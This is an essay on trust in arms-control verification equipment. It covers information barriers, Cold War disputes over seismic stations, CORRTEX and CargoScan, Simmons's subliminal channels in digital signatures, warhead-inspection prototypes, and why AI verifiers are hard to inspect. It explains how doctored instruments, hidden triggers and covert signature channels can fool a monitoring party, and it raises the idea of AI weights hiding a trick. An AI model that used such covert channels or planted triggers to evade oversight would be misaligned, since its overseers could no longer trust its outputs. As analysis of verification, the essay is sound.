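# Capability and inspectability in AI systems for treaty verification

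## What a treaty verifier does and why both sides must trust it

Treaty verification checks whether a state is keeping an agreement it has signed, usually one that limits weapons. Some checks are done from a distance, with satellites that photograph missile silos and seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests. Others need an instrument on the inspected state's territory, close to things that state wants to hide, and its readings can't settle whether the state is complying unless both governments accept the instrument. Arms-control practice has favoured equipment simple enough for each side to take apart and understand. An AI system that reads documents, computer code and photographs could look for many more kinds of cheating, but it is far too large for anyone to examine in that way.

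### One container and two worries

Suppose a treaty requires two nuclear powers to dismantle a few hundred warheads each. One state, the host, presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a warhead. The other state, the inspector, wants to know whether this is true, since a host that hands over convincing dummies keeps its real weapons. The inspector cannot open the container, because warhead designs are among the most closely guarded secrets a state has and the host will not show them to a rival.

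So a machine between the two sides measures the radiation that comes through the container wall, works out whether the pattern fits a warhead, and lights a green lamp or a red one. A verifier is a device, program or AI system like this, whose output shows the parties whether a state is keeping its treaty. This one is an information barrier, which measures secret properties of an object and shows only pass or fail. The restriction matters because the radiation reveals much more than whether the object is a warhead. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and from a full record of them a physicist can work out the isotopic mix of the metal and, with more effort, something about how much of it there is and what surrounds it. The host needs to conceal this record more than anything else, but it is also the best evidence that the object is a warhead.

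The host wants assurance that the machine leaks no secrets, which arms controllers call certification. The inspector wants assurance that the lamp shows the true result, which they call authentication.

If the host builds the machine, certification is easy because its own engineers chose every component. But the inspector must then rely on a green lamp wired by the party that gains most when it lights up. A few extra lines of code could turn the lamp green whenever a technician holds the power button down a second too long. If the inspector builds the machine, authentication is easy, but the host must allow a foreign recording instrument next to a warhead. The machine might store the full radiation record in an undisclosed memory chip. It might also leak information through the timing of the lamp. If the green light can come on after any of sixteen slightly different delays, each inspection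 can leak four bits, and 300 inspections can leak 1,200 bits, enough to record many masses and dimensions.

The obvious ways to reassure one side tend to worry the other. An inspector who doubts the result shown by the machine's lamp will ask to see the raw measurements, or to take the machine home afterwards and open it in a laboratory. The host has to refuse both, because by then the machine has been exposed to the secret. The host would rather keep or destroy the machine, but then the inspector cannot check it for tampering. The inspection can fail even if neither government plans to cheat, because neither can rule out cheating by the other.

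### Capability and inspectability

For a verifier, capability means the range and difficulty of the violations it can recognise. The lamp machine has very little capability because it can be used to answer only one question about one object, so it cannot detect undeclared warheads that the host keeps in another province. Inspectability means how far each side can establish for itself what the verifier does and does not do. Each side has to establish this for itself because it cannot rely on its rival's word about what the machine contains, and it can rely little more on the word of a manufacturer that answers to the rival's government.

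Any verifier will also make mistakes. A false alarm is a report of a violation where there is none, as when a real warhead goes in and the red lamp comes on. A missed violation is a failure to report a real one, as when a dummy gets a green lamp. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For instance, requiring a closer match before the lamp turns green reduces missed violations but causes more false alarms. This tradeoff applies only to honest errors. A fault planted to act once, on the one container that matters, will hardly show up in the machine's average error rate.

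A large AI model has far too many parts for people to inspect one by one. By contrast, one prototype for warhead inspection runs on the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. An engineer who examined one transistor a second would finish in seventy minutes. Large AI models have billions of weights, and examining one with 100 billion at the same pace would take more than 3,000 years.

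Neural network weights have no equivalent of the circuit diagram that explains what each transistor is for. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through long chains of multiplication and addition, with simple nonlinear steps in between, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They aren't written by hand. Training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are right, and a single weight of 0.0173 means nothing on its own. Interpretability methods try to work out, from a network's weights and internal activity, why it behaves as it does. The alternative is a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs.

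A narrow verifier, built or trained for one defined measurement or judgement, may need only a small neural network. General models, such as the large language models that answer questions and write software, can do many tasks they were not specially built for. That breadth would make a general model useful to an inspector who does not know in advance how the host will cheat. It also widens the range of things the model might do that neither side has thought to check.

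Two cryptographic tools solve a smaller part of the problem. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one digit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed the message and that no one has altered it since. Some chips can sign a statement of which program they ran inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment. Two rival states can use a good hash to confirm that the weights they are about to use in March are the ones they both studied in January, but they can't use it to find out whether those weights contain a trick.

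### The proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Convention bans the development of biological weapons and covers nearly every country, but it has no inspectors. A few weeks after the speech, Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, pointed out to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the Convention still lacks a formal verification mechanism half a century after coming into force.

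The gap has a technical cause as well as a political one. The equipment that makes a vaccine or a therapy can also make a weapon, so an observer in the room may not be able to tell which programme is under way. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists now think true verification is impossible for this reason. Trump's speech came as a surprise because the United States had refused to support a verification proposal in 2001, after years of negotiation. Russia called the idea "brilliant". The experts Fluegel describes range from strongly sceptical to enthusiastic about AI, but none of them sees a way for AI tools to close the gap alone.

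Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by an observer who has followed Convention meetings for 29 years, records no fact sheet, concept note or working paper from Washington. On 15 December 2025 the US delegation held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He was more tentative about verification itself, which he said AI might "possibly support", and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his last paragraph. Someone from a non-governmental organisation then asked how one would prepare an AI system for verification, make sure it works, and maintain confidence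 in it. By The Trench's account, the panel sidestepped the questions. A system that "everyone can trust" needs answers to them that satisfy nearly two hundred governments, whereas the container in the earlier example had to satisfy only two.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* offers a more concrete design. It starts from the annual reports that member states already exchange voluntarily, which language software could put into comparable form and check for omissions. Other programs could search procurement notices, patents and scientific papers, and flag a sudden change in what a country buys or a laboratory that abruptly stops publishing. A human analyst would review each flag, and states could then question one another through the Convention's existing consultation procedure. Some flags could be false alarms,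 since a laboratory that stops publishing may have lost its grant rather than turned to weapons work.

Of the 113 states that submitted reports in the year the article cites, 74 restricted access to them. A system trained on the public reports would therefore cover about a third of the total and would examine the most open countries most closely. A state with something to hide could also plant false material in the data the system uses.

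Georgetown Security Studies Review predicts that governments will reject "black box" judgments of their compliance, so it recommends that every AI finding come with explicit reasons and a period for written reply. Yet the one-year pilot it proposes would publish policy-level summaries and withhold the code and models. That may be enough for a system that only suggests questions, but not for one whose output could support an accusation, because the accused state would have no way to check whether the stated reasons were the ones that produced the flag.

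Negotiators have little time to work any of this out. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, the working group that covers compliance and verification had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session before it reports to a review conference in 2027.

### New START and the talks between Washington and Beijing

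Nuclear arms control lost its main working example in the same period. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026, and its on-site inspections had stopped in 2020. Those inspections required less of their equipment than the container does. Inspectors counted objects on missiles and could use a radiation detector to confirm that an object the host declared non-nuclear was non-nuclear. They took no measurements to confirm that a declared warhead was real. A successor treaty that limited warheads in storage, or required their destruction, would probably require such measurements.

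When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that it had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

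After another meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent told an American television channel that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, reports his remarks.

None of this is arms control yet. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the incident channel came with no means of enforcement or verification, and classes them with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War. The Shenzhen understanding would be especially hard to verify. Satellites cannot show whether a human approved a strike or merely pressed a key after software had made the choice, because that depends on procedures and code inside a military command.

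### AI as the instrument and AI as the thing inspected

The biological proposal would use AI to check a weapons treaty, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing might be about AI itself, and checking it might not require AI. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* gives the example of a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a new model. It cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computation, so a power meter could be part of the verifier. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) first addresses how to turn a broad aim into a claim that can be checked. It then discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods, which it describes as complementary and varying in maturity.

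The two roles can also occur in one inspection. A general model could read a company's training logs and source code to check whether the company had broken a cap. The host's secrets would then be its weights and training methods, rather than the shape and composition of a piece of metal, as in the warhead case. Weights are harder to track than warheads because anyone with access can copy them in minutes and then alter them. By the nature of such a treaty, the host is also a state with first-rate AI engineers, who are the people best able to find or plant a weakness in an AI verifier.

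Certification and authentication carry over to treaties about AI with little change. The Lowy Institute warns that a verifying state with its own AI laboratories could go easy on them or use an inspection to spy on a rival's methods. It suggests that Australia, which has no leading laboratories, could contribute to a multilateral verification body, though it concedes that Beijing is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral. An operator with less at stake would have less reason to cheat, but both governments would still need some way to find out what its equipment does.

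## Cold War disputes over inspection equipment supplied by the other side

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for almost thirty years about instruments that one of them wanted to place on the other's territory. These were seismometers, lengths of cable and an X-ray machine, all far simpler than an AI system, and engineers on both sides understood how such equipment worked. The two governments were still slow to agree, and in 1963 and 1979 they reached no agreement on the instruments.

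### Sealed seismic stations, 1962–63

In 1962 seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union feared that they would spy on the way there. That September, three American and three Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conference in London, a private East-West meeting, proposed unmanned seismic stations with sealed recorders, soon called "black boxes". The Federation of American Scientists explained in March 1963 that the equipment and data collection would be under some system of international or "other side" control. The seal would stop the host country from altering the record, and an unmanned station would have no foreign staff who could spy.

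Western governments liked the idea only as a supplement. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament in November that the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified events in the Soviet Union but would not remove the need for verification (Hansard, 1962). Nikita Khrushchev offered three stations in a letter of 19 December. Kennedy replied nine days later in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), objecting that all three sites lay outside the main earthquake zones. Stations there would help detect tremors but do little to identify them as earthquakes, so he asked for several near Kamchatka and Tashkent.

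Kennedy also wanted American or international observers to visit the stations occasionally with portable seismometers, set them on the stations' own pedestals, and compare them with the sealed instruments. This was an early form of authentication, but it required foreign visitors, whom the sealed instruments were meant to replace.

Khrushchev agreed on 7 January to move two of the stations. The two sides then met ten times between 14 and 31 January, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The Soviet delegates gave the Americans a list of 73 permanent seismic stations, and the Americans supplied proposed sites with figures for background noise. Such noise can keep a seismometer from detecting a distant explosion even if its seal is intact. At the last meeting, the Soviet side gave noise levels for its own three sites and then broke off the talks.

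The boxes had not ended the dispute over on-site inspections, either. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that by early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

### The seismic station for Obninsk, 1979

The idea came up again when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a complete test ban between 1977 and 1980. They discussed national seismic stations, which would be built to an agreed standard on each party's territory and send their readings to the other parties. In 1979 the American delegation offered to set up an American station in the Soviet city of Obninsk without waiting for agreement on the whole network. The Soviet side accepted a few months later (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993). By then Soviet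 troops had intervened in Afghanistan and Washington had imposed new controls on technology exports. The United States decided it could not supply the seismographs.

In this case the supplier was afraid of revealing its technology. Letting the host examine a foreign instrument reassures the host but also teaches the host's engineers how to build one. No rule settled the matter. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and three temporary seismic stations were installed around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

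### Data that the host can read but cannot forge

A sealed station also has to send its readings across the host's territory to the inspecting country. The inspector needs data that the host cannot forge, while the host needs to read everything that leaves the country, because a foreign instrument might be reporting more than ground motion. The mathematician Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem for test-ban monitoring at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory.

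Ordinary encryption cannot satisfy both sides. In a single-key cipher, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts messages. If only the inspector and the station hold the key, the host cannot tell whether a message contains seismic data or something else, such as intercepted radio traffic. If the host also has the key, it can read the messages, but it can also fabricate data showing no seismic activity and encrypt it. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, considers a compromise in which the host receives each key after the message has been sent. The host then has to trust the inspector until the key arrives, and a long message could leak a lot of information before then.

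Simmons's answer, authentication without secrecy, uses a cipher with two keys. The station encrypts each message with a secret key, and the host holds the matching decryption key from the start, so it can read every message before forwarding it but cannot produce a new one. Each message contains agreed padding so that the inspector can recognise a fake. In Simmons's example, a message is a 48-bit number followed by sixteen zeros. Only 2^48 of the 2^64 possible encrypted messages decrypt to something ending in sixteen zeros, so a host that sends one at random has one chance in 65,536 of fooling the inspector. A modern digital signature serves the same purpose and leaves the message readable.

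Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, extended the scheme by linking two or more such channels, one contributed by each party. Each party had to trust only its own part, and a forgery would escape detection only if all the parties conspired. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the measuring system was sound and that any cheating would target the data. A host could muffle the seismometer, and the data would still be authentic but would not show a test. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) later recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations of the test-ban monitoring network.

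### Hidden messages inside valid signatures

Simmons also found a way to cheat in his own scheme. Suppose the station secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's decryption key correctly decrypts messages encrypted with either one. The host decrypts a message, finds the expected seismic reading and forwards it. The inspector checks which key the station used and reads that choice as a 0 or a 1. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In this version, each hidden bit weakens the protection against forgery because it doubles the number of acceptable encrypted messages. In the earlier example, one hidden bit improves the forger's odds to one in 32,768.

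With digital signatures the hidden message can be much longer and costs nothing in protection. One of the two schemes that Simmons used was devised by Taher ElGamal. It works with remainders: "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23. The public values are a prime p, a suitable base w, and k = w^u mod p, where u is the signer's secret key. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r that shares no factor with p − 1, computes x = w^r mod p, and finds the y that satisfies

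m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair x and y. Anyone can check it by confirming that w^m and k^x · x^y leave the same remainder when divided by p.

To smuggle out a number, the signer uses it in place of the random r. With toy values of p = 23, w = 5 and u = 3, k is 10. The station signs the innocent message 10 and smuggles out the number 7 by setting r = 7, which gives x = 17 and y = 13. The host runs the check, gets 9 on both sides and correctly accepts the signature as genuine. The inspector, who knows u, solves the equation above for r and gets 7.

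The host might demand to see r, but a host that knows r can solve the same equation for u and then forge any message. The inspector therefore has an honest reason to refuse, and the host cannot tell whether that is the real reason. Real signatures use numbers hundreds of digits long, and Simmons showed that the hidden message could be as long as the open one. J. M. Pollard broke the other scheme Simmons used within a week of the conference where Simmons presented the work.

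The best-known account of how subliminal channels were discovered is less certain than the mathematics behind them. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a plan in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. Each silo would hold a sealed unit that reported whether a missile was present, with a signature that the Soviet side could verify and the Americans could not forge. Simmons realised that the signatures might also carry hidden bits. Ten bits would be enough to identify one silo in 1,000, since 2^10 is 1,024, so the signatures could reveal which silos were occupied, and an attacker would need that information.

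Klaus Schmeh, who retold the story on ScienceBlogs, had doubts about it. A reader told him that the SALT II treaty, which the plan supposedly served, required no such cut in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused them with the later MX. Simmons wrote his account about twenty years after the events, from notes he no longer fully understood, and Schmeh could not reconstruct the attack from it. One commenter suggested that the mistake was letting the Soviet side choose its own algorithm. According to Simmons, the National Security Agency thought the trick worked in theory but was easy to prevent, and the plan ended because of its cost rather than its cryptography. These doubts do not affect the 1985 paper, whose equations anyone can check.

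### Measuring a bomb from ten metres away

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990. For most of the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, based on readings from seismic stations outside Soviet territory.

Van der Vink and Paine blame an inadequate correction for geology. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a formula fitted to Nevada tests overestimates the yield of explosions in most other places. It once gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. American analysts knew about this bias, but they applied only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested.

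President Reagan asked for a different instrument, CORRTEX, which the inspector would bring to the host's test site. The inspector's team lowers an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and a recorder on the surface tracks its remaining length. This gives the speed of the shock wave, from which the team estimates the yield. For a test near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The host also had to worry that a foreign cable so close to a nuclear device, wired to a foreign computer, might pick up signals other than the shock wave.

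In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's experts assess its methods on a nuclear test. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX readings from the American test in Nevada ranged from 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismometers had put the same explosion at 140 kilotons, the planned yield. These results are compatible. The Reagan administration had said that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 140-kiloton explosion could give a reading as high as 182. But the results gave no reason to think CORRTEX was the better instrument, and the congressional Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would do about as well.

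Van der Vink and Paine suspect that officials who opposed a complete test ban liked CORRTEX for its limitations. It works only when the inspector knows of a test in advance, so it is useless against secret ones. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had its own seismic stations to defend, but a former Pentagon official also wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw these limits as virtues. In his preface to Krass's *Verification* (1985), Frank Blackaby had warned that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. Better equipment does not resolve such disagreements. In this case the governments did reach agreement, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) attributes the treaty's ratification in December 1990 to the experiment's success.

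### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk, 1990

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The factory at Votkinsk in the Urals could still build the longer-range SS-25, so American inspectors lived at its gate and checked what came out. A Soviet team did the same at Magna, Utah. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans measured vehicles with an infrared scanner connected to a computer, while the Soviet inspectors used a long pole with black and white stripes. The American hosts could check the pole for hidden functions by looking at it.

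The Americans also brought CargoScan, a giant X-ray machine for imaging a missile through its canister inside the railcar. Before it could run, Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, then the equipment and operating procedures, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's official history. A memorandum of December 1989 authorised the machine. The Americans declared it ready in February 1990, but Soviet officials disagreed, raising concerns about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that Soviet officials also worried about the effect of X-rays on the missile's solid fuel and about the design details an image might reveal.

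On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviet side refused to let it go through the scanner. The two teams put it in an inspection building and watched it together for eight days while their governments talked. On 9 March the Americans asked to have the canister opened, as the treaty allowed. According to Lifflander, they shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages, which was consistent with an SS-25, because the banned SS-20 had two. The railcar then left unscanned, and two more followed it that day.

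Secretary of State James Baker lodged a formal protest. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the agency's history, experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operational changes to meet the Soviet concerns, and the machine was scanning railcars by the end of March. The Soviet side had approved the machine in principle in the December paperwork but later objected to what it would record in practice. For those eight days, the inspectors' best evidence came from looking under an open lid with a flashlight.

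### The equipment rules of 1990

The verification protocol to the threshold treaty set out a procedure for handling disputes of this kind. The inspecting side first delivers a sample of all the equipment it plans to use, with specifications and electrical diagrams. The host side may examine every component. It has 45 days to approve each item or name the features it finds too intrusive or unsafe, and the inspecting side may then submit a modified version.

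For a test, the inspector can deliver two identical sets of equipment in sealed containers. The host chooses one for use, adds its own seals to the inspector's, and takes the other away for up to 30 days to examine it with no inspector present. For the sensing cables that go nearest the bomb, the host first mixes the two sets and randomly divides the pieces into two new sets. The inspector's staff may escort the chosen set to the site and check their seals before anyone opens it. After the test, the host has another 30 days with the used equipment, again with no inspector present, and may erase its memory.

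Duplicate sets ease the conflict between certification and authentication. The host's engineers can study one set as closely as they like, while the set that takes the measurement stays under both sides' seals until the inspector's staff unpack it. If the inspector brings only one set, the host examines it alone before the test, and the inspector has to trust that it came back unaltered.

If the supplier doctors one of the two sets, there is an even chance that the host picks the doctored set for use and examines the clean one. Over ten tests, the supplier's chance of escaping detection every time is one in 1,024. If the supplier doctors both sets, the host is certain to examine a doctored one. The protection from choosing between sets therefore depends on whether the engineers recognise a doctored part when they see it. If they would spot it only one time in ten, the supplier does best to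 doctor both sets, and it succeeds nine times in ten.

So both the component inspection and the duplicate sets depend on engineers being able to take the equipment apart and understand it. They must also be able to reassemble it, because the protocol requires the host to return the spare set in its original condition, except for up to 150 metres of cable that the host may cut out. Seals and escorts work even on equipment that nobody understands, as does erasing memories, provided that the host knows where they all are.

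The rules for data fall in between. At the seismic stations, the inspector must give the host a copy of every recording, with a description of the format and a program to read it. This works well for ground motion, because an expert knows what a record should look like, but less well for data that include random-looking numbers, as Simmons's signatures do.

Two copies of an AI model's weights are easier to compare than two crates of cable, because matching hashes show that they are identical. But choosing between identical copies at random doesn't help, since any trick in one is also in the other. The host's engineers would still have to recognise the trick among billions of numbers, whereas designers of information barriers for warheads have tried to give such engineers very few parts to examine.

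## How warhead inspection devices are kept simple enough to examine

An information barrier turns radiation into a green or red light in a few steps, and an engineer has to understand all of them to rule out a trick. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype whose steps are easy to follow. Gamma rays from the container strike a sodium iodide crystal, each causing a faint flash. A light sensor behind the crystal turns the flash into a voltage pulse, which is higher for a more energetic gamma ray. A digitiser converts the pulse's height into a number. A processor then counts the pulses of each height to produce a spectrum, and compares it with what the two sides have agreed a warhead should look like. If the match is close enough, the green light comes on.

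The detector's response can drift, so it needs a fixed reference. Several of these devices use ordinary welding rods containing thorium, which sit around the crystal and emit gamma rays at a known energy. The processor finds their peak and rescales the whole spectrum to match. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) points out that a host could throw off this calibration by hiding another radiation source nearby, so the inspector also has to consider the room around the device.

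### Attributes and templates

The two sides can define a warhead by its attributes, which are measurable properties with agreed thresholds. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* (Yan and Glaser) describes a Russian device called AVNG that checks three attributes. Plutonium must be present, there must be more than 2 kilograms of it, and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be below 0.1. Russian scientists built AVNG with American support and demonstrated it to a joint audience at Sarov in 2009.

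An attribute device stores no secrets, and both sides can watch it measure an unclassified piece of plutonium. But a host could keep the warhead and satisfy all three AVNG thresholds with 2.1 kilograms of spare weapons-grade plutonium in a can. Measuring more attributes makes this deception harder. An American system demonstrated to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000 measured six, including the age of the plutonium and the symmetry of the piece. A Chinese weapons institute completed a similar system in 2011.

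Thresholds also have to be loose, because plutonium is so dense that it absorbs most of the gamma rays from its own interior, and a detector outside picks up mainly those from the surface. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, warns that the mass threshold may have to be considerably lower than the real mass.

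The other method compares each item with a template, which is a stored measurement of a trusted reference item. Nobody has to negotiate a figure for the plutonium mass, and a can of spare metal will not match unless its radiation resembles that of the whole warhead. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat. The weak point is the reference item, which they call the "golden warhead". If the host supplies a dummy as the reference, every later dummy will match it. The usual remedy is for the inspector to pick the reference from warheads deployed on missiles, on the assumption that a state does not arm its missiles with fakes. The template is secret, so someone must store it for years without either side reading or changing it.

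*Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) reports that in American trials at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, templates clearly distinguished different types of weapon, but telling apart two weapons of the same type was very difficult. A template device can therefore confirm that a container holds a warhead of a declared type. It probably cannot rule out that the host has presented the same warhead twice, so inspectors need seals and serial numbers to check for that.

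### Prototypes since the late 1980s

Kütt and Glaser compared the processors and software of the main prototypes. Several contain a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange by loading a file.

| Device | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET (US, from the late 1980s) | Intel 186 and an FPGA | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
| AMS/IB (US, shown at Los Alamos in 2000) | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS and Windows |
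| TRIS (US, 2001) | 586 | Not given | ROM-DOS |
| UK-Norway device | ATmega2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX (Princeton, 2015) | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II (Princeton, 2019) | 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe built-in software |

AMS/IB needed four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine the results. A successor used only one, but it ran Windows XP, whose source code neither government's inspectors could freely read. Kütt and Glaser conclude that most of the project teams praised simplicity but, with a few exceptions, "failed to live up to this goal". They were promoting a rival design, but they also counted their own IBX among the complicated devices. Its parts cost only $700, according to *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* by Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, and its software was public. However, the design of its central circuit board was not fully public, and the device ran Python scripts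 on Linux, which contains millions of lines of code.

The UK-Norway device came closest to a joint product. A country with nuclear weapons and one without agreed on its design and built it from parts anyone can buy. It checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2015) reports tests on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, a change to make the analysis more accurate, and further tests in 2014. By then the device worked in the laboratory, but the partners had not settled how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field.

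Kütt and Glaser found that almost thirty years of work had produced no device that satisfied both a host and an inspector. Glaser and colleagues know of one case in which American authorities certified an information barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors could not authenticate it. Treaties have relied on much simpler equipment. In *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) identify only one radiation detector ever used under a nuclear weapons limitation treaty, a simple neutron counter. New START provided for its use on objects declared non-nuclear, and under the INF Treaty it helped inspectors distinguish an SS-25 missile in its canister, with one warhead, from an SS-20, with three.

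### The American and Russian trusted processors

TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, shows that a simple comparison can require a lot of supporting machinery. Its designers assumed that the host would supply the equipment, because protecting warhead secrets came first, so they had to give the inspector reasons to trust a machine built by the other side. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes how they did this.

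The device has two computers in a welded steel case, separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once a measurement begins, the red computer may send only whole numbers from a fixed list, each standing for a message such as pass or fail, so a single fault on the red side should not put a spectrum on the display. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest version, which keeps this division.

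The weld serves as a fingerprint because metal crystallises at random as it cools. A scanner that induces small electric currents in the steel can recognise the pattern in about ten minutes, and can also find holes that someone has drilled and filled. To check the software, the inspector types in a key, and each computer produces a hash of the key together with all its programs. The inspector compares these hashes with those from an identical machine known to be correct. Using a new key each time stops the host from storing the correct hashes in advance. However, a doctored machine could keep a clean copy of the programs in spare memory and hash that copy, so the inspector also needs to know how much memory the machine has.

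Another gap in the original TRIS was that its digitiser, a commercial instrument, sat outside the welded case, so scanning the welds gave no assurance about the part that produced the spectrum. Later versions used a custom digitiser inside the case.

Engineers at Snezhinsk, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design centres, studied the Sandia processor and designed one with stricter limits on complexity. Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, in *Trusted Processor*, rejected ready-made computer modules like those in TRIS because they have many-layered circuit boards and need an operating system. Their own boards have two layers, so an inspector can see every connection without X-rays. They wrote the software in assembly language, in which each line corresponds to one processor instruction. The output is a single bit, which the display shows after a fixed delay because the time a calculation takes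 can reveal something about the isotopic mix.

Full documentation may not expose every trick in the software, though Kryukov and colleagues were confident that it would. Kütt and colleagues mention that an annual contest for malicious code that looks innocent used a hypothetical information barrier as its subject in 2015.

The Russian team was more worried about chips. Documents describe what a chip should contain, but nobody can quickly confirm that the silicon matches. In the worst case, the team wrote, ordinary components could together form a "shadow processor" that alters the result. This kind of tampering needs both a hidden mechanism and a signal to activate it. The team could not rule out the mechanism, so they proposed blocking the signal with a shielded case and detectors that wipe the memory if anything gets in. But an information barrier has to let in radiation from the container,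 which the host prepares. A weak extra source inside the container could add an unusual feature to the spectrum, and a doctored chip could treat that feature as the signal.

### An information barrier on an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser tried to find out how simple a computer could do the job. Their second prototype, IBX II, is an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s with two added circuit cards. One card supplies high voltage to the light sensor. The other captures the peak of each pulse and digitises it, and the computer keeps eight bits of the result, enough to sort gamma rays into 256 channels. The Apple's 6502 processor, which has 4,237 transistors, does all later processing. The program is about 4,000 bytes long and uses less than 1,500 bytes of working memory.

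A measurement stops after 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical 2,000 a second. The processor merges the channels into twelve broad energy bins and compares them with the template by adding up, over all the bins,

(M − T)² / T

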